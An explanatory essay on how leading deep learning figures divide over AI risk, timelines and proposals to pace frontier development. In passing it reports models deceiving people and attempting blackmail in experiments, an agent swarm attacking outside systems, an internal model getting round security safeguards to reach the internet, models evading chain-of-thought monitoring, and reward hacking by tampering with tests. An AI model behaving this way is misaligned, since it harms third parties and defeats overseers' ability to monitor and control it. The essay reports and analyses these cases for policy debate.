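# What divides the second generation of deep learning leaders on AI risk

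## Who these leaders are and what they disagree about

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence in which a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers, learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun laid its foundations over several decades, and the field was out of fashion for much of that time. The second generation are the people who made their names in deep learning between about 2006 and 2016, when it began to work. Many of them now run or advise the organisations that build the most capable AI systems.

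They disagree sharply about how dangerous those systems are. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for AI companies to slow improvements to their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A few days later Andrew Ng, who had worked with Amodei years before, told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). Others in the same generation expect AI to far exceed human ability but think this will require ideas that today's methods lack. The dispute has also reached politics. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a growing rift among technology leaders over regulation.

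### Nine people and a loose boundary

The year 2006 is a convenient starting point because Hinton and his students showed a practical way to train networks with many layers that year. One of those students, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, had been thinking of quitting AI when he met Hinton in 2004, a sign of how poor the field's prospects looked. The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

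Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and Hinton, his doctoral supervisor. He later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, where he is chief executive. The company had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, a professor at Stanford, led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet was trained on. She later co-founded World Labs, a company that works on AI's understanding of three-dimensional space.

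Andrej Karpathy, a former doctoral student of Li's, was a founding member of OpenAI and then directed AI at Tesla. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on the first stage of training its models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, spent a few months at Anthropic, then moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco start-up where he is chief scientist.

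Ng taught at Stanford, helped start the Google Brain research team and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera. He now runs DeepLearning.AI, which offers AI courses, and AI Fund, which builds start-ups. Amodei began as a biologist, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best route to medical progress. In 2016 he and Schulman helped write an early paper on accidents in AI systems.

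The other three founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, is chairman of what is now Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, well before most of his colleagues took the subject seriously. Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI, but *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) names Ali Farhadi as the leader of the company's Superintelligence team.

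The nine leaders rose to prominence in the same years and are influential now, but "generation" is a rough word for them. Legg is about fourteen years older than Schulman. Ng supervised the doctorate of the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who later supervised Schulman's. Suleyman came to the field as an entrepreneur and has never been a researcher in the ordinary sense. There is also a good case for adding Abbeel, Salakhutdinov or Ian Goodfellow, a student of Bengio's who invented a well-known method for generating images.

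They also know one another's work closely. Sutskever, Schulman, Karpathy and Amodei all worked at OpenAI, and Ng and Li each directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Their disagreement is therefore hard to attribute to ignorance of the technology or differences in schooling.

### How developers make a current model

Most of the argument concerns large language models and the systems companies build on them. Developers make a large language model in two main stages and then put it to use.

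The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, and often images and other data, and has the network predict the next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer slightly more probable. Knowing some chemistry helps a model predict the text of a chemistry textbook, and the model acquires most of its general knowledge by learning to make such predictions.

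Developers measure progress by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, meaning that it is as unsure as a person choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity became politically important in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a yardstick for coordinating a slowdown, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026).

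Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same method. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion and a very similar design, and it could do many things GPT-2 could not. People hope scaling will improve generalization, which is good performance on cases unlike those in the training data.

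The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people comparing two answers, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Schulman led the design of one of the standard algorithms for this, published in 2017. The weakness of this training is that it favours whatever the score measures, so a model that tampers with a test may earn the same reward as one that repairs the faulty program.

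That gap is one reason people worry about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act on the intentions and values its makers mean it to have. Alignment is distinct from ability, since a more capable model with the wrong aim is better at pursuing it.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. A plain chatbot, by contrast, answers and then waits. To turn a chatbot's model into an agent, developers connect it to software that carries out its commands, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message. The model reads the result of each command and picks the next until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it.

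Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across intellectual tasks. The nine leaders draw that line in different places, so their predicted dates for AGI are hard to compare. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and train their own successors, with each better system speeding up the next. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this was starting to happen across the industry, and Karpathy's job at Anthropic, according to Axios, includes launching a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

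An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Schulman's company publishes its main model, Inkling, in this form, while Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private and sells access to the model.

### What a crux is

A crux is a question that would change a person's conclusion if they answered it differently. Suppose two people argue about whether to slow AI. Both want new medicines, and both would accept a two-year delay to avoid a catastrophe. But one expects dangerous systems in 2028 and the other in 2060. The date is a crux for the second person because she would change sides if she came to expect them in 2028. The electricity that data centres use may also come up, but it is a side issue if neither would change sides over it.

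When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception, so studying them for alignment problems seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought current models were a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and he supported slowing down. He had worried about AI's risks since at least 2016, so his values do not seem to have changed much. He had changed his mind about the factual question of whether researchers could learn enough from existing models to make a delay worthwhile.

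### Four separate questions

Most of what divides the nine comes down to four questions.

1. Will scaling current methods reach general intelligence soon? This contains two claims, that the present recipe is sufficient and that the remaining work will take years, not decades. A person can accept either one without the other.
2. Will capable systems become autonomous agents? A system might answer any examination question and still do nothing until somebody asks. The issue is whether companies will build, and training will produce, systems that pursue goals for long periods without supervision, possibly including goals that nobody chose for them.
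3. Can alignment be solved as an engineering problem along the way? If so, developers can find and repair the faults of each model before a much stronger one arrives, as aircraft makers learned from crashes. If not, the first serious failure may be one that nobody is in a position to repair.
4. Is open access or concentrated power the greater danger? Once a company has released an open-weight model it cannot recall it from a criminal or a hostile state. Keeping the strongest models closed leaves them in the hands of a few companies and governments.

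The leaders' views do not fit on a single scale from optimist to pessimist, though much press coverage presents them that way.

Sutskever named his company after superintelligence and plainly expects it, but he is not satisfied with existing models. According to *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (Gilad, 2026), a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, the company aims to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to a user in real time. Ng is confident about agents. He expects automated workflows to define the industry's next phase but puts AGI decades away, according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). Someone with those views could regard agents as ordinary software that is useful and fairly easy to control.

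Suleyman and Amodei have similar timelines but disagree about alignment. Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, as Lichtenberg reported in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (2026). He has also said that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to Constantin's *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (2026). Amodei believes that careful developers can build AI safely. He objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability because he thinks it depends heavily on what developers and the societies that govern them choose to do.

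Leaders who agree on the other questions may still disagree about concentrated power. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous may want a few careful companies to control it, or may think that no company deserves such control.

If each question had a yes-or-no answer, there would be sixteen possible combinations, though some are easier to hold than others. If general intelligence is thirty years off, for example, engineers have longer to work on alignment. If capable systems never act on their own, a faulty aim does less harm. An answer to one question does not dictate the answers to the rest, but evidence about one can shift the odds on another.

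### Facts, values and interests

All four questions are largely about facts, including facts about the future that nobody can check yet. Experiments and the performance of new models provide evidence on these questions, but some of the leaders' disagreement is not about facts.

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On his view, then, people would die because of delay. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much certain benefit to give up now to reduce the chance of disaster later. Measurements of pretraining loss can't settle that disagreement, nor can they answer Lennard (2026), who argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws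 attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Her complaint is mainly about priorities, so a reader could share it and still expect superintelligence next year.

Several of these leaders also have a financial interest in the debate. In September 2026, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale took place on 19 November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Ng goes further, accusing the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. But Ng builds AI start-ups, which have reason to prefer light rules, and Suleyman runs a competitor of the company whose training methods he attacks.

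A conflict of interest is a good reason to look for evidence from somebody else, but it is not itself evidence that a claim is false, and it does not show that the speaker is insincere. Karpf objects to leaving the industry to police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A company's interests can also conflict. A slowdown that kept AI companies in their current order would suit Anthropic, which is in front, but it would also delay the products that its new shareholders are paying for.

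## The view that danger is near and development must be slowed

Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Schulman expect AI to match or overtake people at most intellectual work within years, and all four hold senior posts at companies that are building it. Broadly, they think the danger is serious and that developers can reduce it if they have enough time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came to the field slightly later and has argued much the same. Amodei has made the case at greatest length, in four essays published between January and November 2026. Over those months he went from asking for disclosure laws to asking governments to limit how fast AI improves.

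### Amodei's argument in January 2026

Amodei worries about a particular level of ability, which he calls powerful AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number and speed of the copies matter as much as their intelligence, because a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people, though slow machinery and experiments would hold them back. In January he thought such a system might be only one or two years away but could also be considerably further off.

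Amodei starts from the premise that AI's abilities grow smoothly. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He argues that models keep improving even as public opinion about AI swings up and down. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models that could scarcely program four years earlier now produced most of the software at the leading AI developers. Such a trend is decent evidence that next year's models will be better. It is weaker evidence about when AI will reach any particular threshold, because nobody knows how much more models must improve to match a Nobel-level scientist. Amodei concedes that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines.

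He adds that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, the start of recursive self-improvement. Amodei described the process at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Engineers at Anthropic were already letting the model write their code and then editing it, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the session, *Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on the Day After AGI* (2026). He thought models might handle all of software engineering within six to twelve months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Amodei acknowledged that chip manufacturing and training time still limit the loop. But even a partial loop gives less warning than smooth growth would.

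The remaining premise is that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave, because nobody writes its aims into it line by line. Amodei rejects the old argument that a system trained on many tasks must end up seeking power, which he regards as loose reasoning mistaken for proof. He also rejects the reply that models trained to follow instructions will simply follow them, since models in Anthropic's own experiments have deceived people and even attempted blackmail. At Davos he treated these faults as engineering problems that researchers can solve.

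Amodei's argument depends on all three premises. He fears erratic models that become very capable within a few product cycles, before anyone has learned to correct them. An erratic model with little ability would only be a nuisance, and if very capable models arrived slowly, researchers would have years to study their faults.

He criticizes people who share this worry but express it badly. He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. He writes that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A backlash followed, which he thinks was no better grounded in the facts. By 2026, he writes, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had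 been in 2023.

In January he drew a modest policy conclusion from this. He thought his forecasts might be wrong and that regulation often backfires, so he wanted governments to start with transparency laws and use what they learned to decide whether stronger rules were necessary. Shakeel Hashim criticized this step-by-step approach in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass its transparency law for AI developers until September 2025. Hashim asked why anyone should expect binding rules in less than a year when light ones had taken almost three.

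The objection was right on Amodei's own dates, and by June he had accepted much of it. He now wanted government to treat frontier models, the most capable of their time, somewhat as it treats aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Officials could block a model that failed. He had changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was alarmingly good at finding security flaws in software. He left open the possibility of stricter rules if AI came to look more like nuclear material than aircraft.

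### From a request for tools to a call for a slowdown

Also in June, Axios reported that Anthropic had become the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of several competing companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

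A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Nearly half, 533, worked at Anthropic, while 330 worked at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Schulman is listed first and Amodei seventh, with Pachocki between them. The senior Google DeepMind signatories near the top are Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety, not Hassabis or Legg.

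"Pace" was a careful choice of verb. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants much stronger measures, takes pacing to mean moderating when AI above a given level of ability is developed in a given place, in *How to pace the US frontier*. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to it. Many signatories wanted better chatbots and better medicine, but they were afraid of going from today's models to superintelligence in a year or so.

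The signatories turned to government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the frontier advances almost as fast without it. If every company slows down, none falls behind, but each needs a way to check that the others have slowed down too, which the tools were meant to provide.

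Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). In *An Alien Mind*, he recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after their first encouraging results with reasoning models, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetime.

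Part of Pachocki's reason was that OpenAI's main method of catching bad behaviour is becoming less reliable. The company monitors a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki explained that models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and that improved pretraining lets them do more without writing it down. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, and wanted governments to make coordination a priority. OpenAI would hold back its own scaling as needed but could not solve the problem alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases it in *An Alien Mind*.

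On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person, a coincidence Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The agents were still far from running AI research on their own. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki himself gave the best argument against his proposal. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, though he refused to let that become "an excuse for recklessness". His plan for better safeguards centres on an automated AI researcher, which could presumably speed up the work he wants to slow.

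Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared within a week and named two developments that had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He had expected in January that this feedback loop would strengthen, and he now reported that it had. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

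That forecast goes beyond the evidence, because one incident shows that agents can behave this way but not how quickly their ability to do damage will grow. To his credit, Amodei gave a date when people can check it, September 2027, twelve months after his essay.

He now asked for a slowdown, during which training would continue. An extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability, he wrote, would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments. Democracies would then seek whatever agreement they could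 get with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles, set out with quotations by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins training a frontier model or putting one to use internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
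2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. Government can block a commercial release, and it can also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The law stops companies from letting AI build its own successors without human involvement.
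5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates the rate at which abilities advance across the whole industry.

The extension to internal use is the largest change from June, when Amodei asked for regulatory power over deployment. It follows from his argument, because a model that is never released can still help design the next one. A regulator who inspected only finished products would therefore step in too late.

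He had to decide which uses of AI in AI development the speed limit would cover. They range from writing code that filters training data, which is harmless and which Anthropic has used AI to do for years, to what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human understanding of the process. He proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, though its researchers could keep using older ones. This would give people two or three months to study each new model before it influenced the next.

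Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI had delayed training in September because one of its internal models had got round security safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

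Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he sharply criticizes other parts of Amodei's essay.

### Timelines, pauses and treaties

The widest gap in expected dates within the group is between Amodei and Hassabis. Stellar Moments records that at Davos, Amodei expected models to match or exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks within one to two years. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of systems with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, whereas a chemist has to make a compound to find out whether it works. He thought choosing a good question or inventing a hypothesis might be harder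 still, and suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" were needed. Both agreed that the outcome depends on how well AI systems can build other AI systems.

Legg has said for more than a decade that there is about an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, which puts him between his co-founder and Amodei. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that AI might be able to do his job in about five years. He added that if AGI came much sooner than expected, companies might want to slow training and deployment until they were confident they could handle it safely, and that they would need to coordinate. His signature in July 2026 is consistent with that view.

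A difference of a few years in when someone expects AGI affects what is worth attempting. Someone who expects it around 2030 can hope for an international agreement first, while someone who expects it in 2027 has to rely mostly on what companies and one or two governments can do quickly. At Davos, Amodei was asked, in effect, to follow Hassabis's timeline. He said he could not because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work something out.

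Amodei's position on a pause is a little unsettled. In Part 2 he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A week later, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), he said he would support a pause if it included a verifiable freeze in China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) describes him as less supportive, saying he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering but doubted that such an agreement would last. His conditional support is consistent with Part 2 if "infeasible" means that he does not expect the condition to be met. His objection to a pause is therefore partly practical, and a reliable way of verifying one ought to soften it.

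Hassabis puts more weight on cooperation between countries. At Davos he called for international minimum standards for deployment, while admitting that neither side could slow down alone without an enforceable agreement. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical safety problem if they have enough time and the best people work on it together, but he worries that too many competing projects will prevent that. Amodei would start in the United States, using export controls to keep Chinese developers behind so that American companies can use some of their lead to work on safety.

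### Are the measures strong enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but he changed the figure to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days for each generation of Claude. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if it takes six more generations before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, and nothing advances during each wait, the policy would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

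The delay may be even shorter than 84 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ran the proposals through the group's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He estimated that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid improvement, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The gap between his figures and Häggström's makes sense because researchers can keep working during the wait with last month's model, which is nearly as good.

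A 60-to-90-day wait does better in the same model, delaying the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For those figures, Lifland generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The six-week delay in pretraining has the smallest effect, two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. All these numbers are medians from very wide distributions. Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low, but it would have to be far too low for the true delay to be months.

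It is fairer to judge Amodei's proposal by his own standard than by Häggström's. He said that an extra year or two, well spent, would greatly reduce the risk. The best result in Lifland's modelling is five months. The rest would have to come from longer waits, which Amodei's proposal allows, or from his fifth principle, that government should block models that cross certain thresholds of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap has the advantage that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas the delay from a safety threshold depends on what regulators decide about each model.

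Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice, and supports the first three principles outright. He disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time alignment needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard for an international agreement, and resume, slowly, only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei's plan is the right kind but needs to be stronger if a year or two of study is enough, and it would fail if alignment takes ten years, even if every American company followed it fully.

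Some readers doubted that Anthropic had really delayed pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. This is a good argument for having evaluators inside the company, because they could tell whether the delay was real and outsiders cannot.

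### Why a company that fears the race stays in it

Lawfare quotes Anthropic's longstanding description of its existence as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. In Part 2 Amodei explains how he thinks this helps everyone else, through a process he calls a Race to the Top. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can copy, and its reputation attracts staff whom those companies also want. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other firms almost always become much more interested in the practice.

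Amodei admits that the process works best for the company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that although Anthropic's example may encourage rivals to copy its safety practices, its success also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is setting is "woefully inadequate", so even perfect imitation by rivals would not justify the faster development.

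It is hard to establish how much imitation there has been. A White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators after Anthropic had committed to them, and OpenAI's leaders published proposals on the same day as Part 2. But Pachocki had called for a slowdown several days before Amodei did, and OpenAI had just had a serious scare with its own models, so the companies may have been responding to the same events. Amodei's recruiting story is plausible and specific, but he is its source and has more reason than anyone to believe it.

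The case for Anthropic staying in the race depends above all on what would happen if it left. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave illustrative numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, even for someone appalled by a 20% chance of disaster. The reasoning is valid, but both numbers are guesses that leave out Anthropic's effect on how fast others move. If its departure led them to slow down, or prompted a government to step in, the 60% might rise above 80%.

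Häggström rejects this way of deciding. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, and that Anthropic should stop on its own and tell the public why. His principle is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster. But if a less careful company took the lead within a few months, the delay would be short and the danger might be greater. So his argument also depends on a prediction about how competitors and governments would react, and nobody has tested one.

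Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training in the autumn of 2026 without an agreement. This is limited evidence against the usual account of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company can slow down alone without losing too much ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but companies can evidently delay for weeks and stay competitive. Anthropic therefore has plenty of room to slow down further before it would lose its influence, and Amodei has not shown that 14 days is near the limit.

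Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the people who would have to reach that conclusion run a company whose value depends on AI being safe to build. Amodei himself has said of the industry that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his second principle would give the government, as well as the company, the power to call a halt.

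## The view that superintelligence is coming but needs new ideas

Amodei's case for urgency depends on present methods carrying AI most of the way to superhuman ability. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) doubts that they will. He helped build AlexNet and GPT-3, two of the systems that persuaded the field to build larger networks. But he thinks current models learn far less well than people do, and that more computing power alone will not fix this. Andrej Karpathy held a milder version of this view in October 2025 and has since changed part of it.

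### From scaling back to research

Sutskever set out his position in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He said that from 2012 to about 2020 researchers tried many ideas on small computers and kept whatever worked, and that from about 2020 to 2025 they focused on scaling. Companies liked scaling because GPT-3 and the scaling laws had made it a low-risk way to spend money, whereas paying researchers to look for new ideas is much riskier.

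He thought the second period was ending, partly because the supply of pretraining data is finite and partly because the computers were already enormous. He said another hundredfold increase would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. So the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He knew that companies had moved on to scaling reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power because each long attempt at a task teaches the model only a little, but he asked whether that was the most productive way to use the computers.

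Sutskever had himself changed direction. Early on, SSI said it planned to "scale in peace", according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). By the time of the interview, he was calling SSI an "age of research" company.

History gives some support to Sutskever's view that a small company can find and prove the next important idea. He points to AlexNet, which ran on two graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks. He also notes that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He added that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, when SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that his rivals spread their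 computing power over many projects and had to reserve much of it for serving customers.

SSI has nevertheless raised more money since then. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company gained access to that computing platform in July 2026. This is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel, that building the best possible system takes far more computing power than proving an idea. Anyone who finds the missing idea will therefore probably still need a very large computer.

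Readers of the interview often took Sutskever to mean that scaling was finished. He had said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but had immediately added that they would continue to improve. Three days after the interview appeared, he wrote on X to correct this impression. He said scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The corrected claim is more careful and harder to refute, because steady progress no longer counts against it. The evidence against it would be a model, built by existing methods, that learns an unfamiliar job as reliably as a person does and from as little experience.

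### The argument from poor generalization

Sutskever began by asking why models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. This can go on indefinitely, and he found it puzzling that the same system could excel at difficult programming problems.

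One explanation Sutskever offered, not very seriously, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was about how companies choose training tasks. Pretraining uses all the data there is, but reinforcement learning requires someone to choose the tasks, and researchers who want good scores on release day take inspiration from the published tests. This would do little harm if models generalized well, since practice on the tests would also improve their other work. Sutskever thinks they generalize badly, so the practice raises their scores without making them more useful.

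Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that current models resemble the first student, but that their training is even more lopsided because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

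The comparison leads to his main claim, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data in a pretraining run and knows much less than the model, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes the model makes. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

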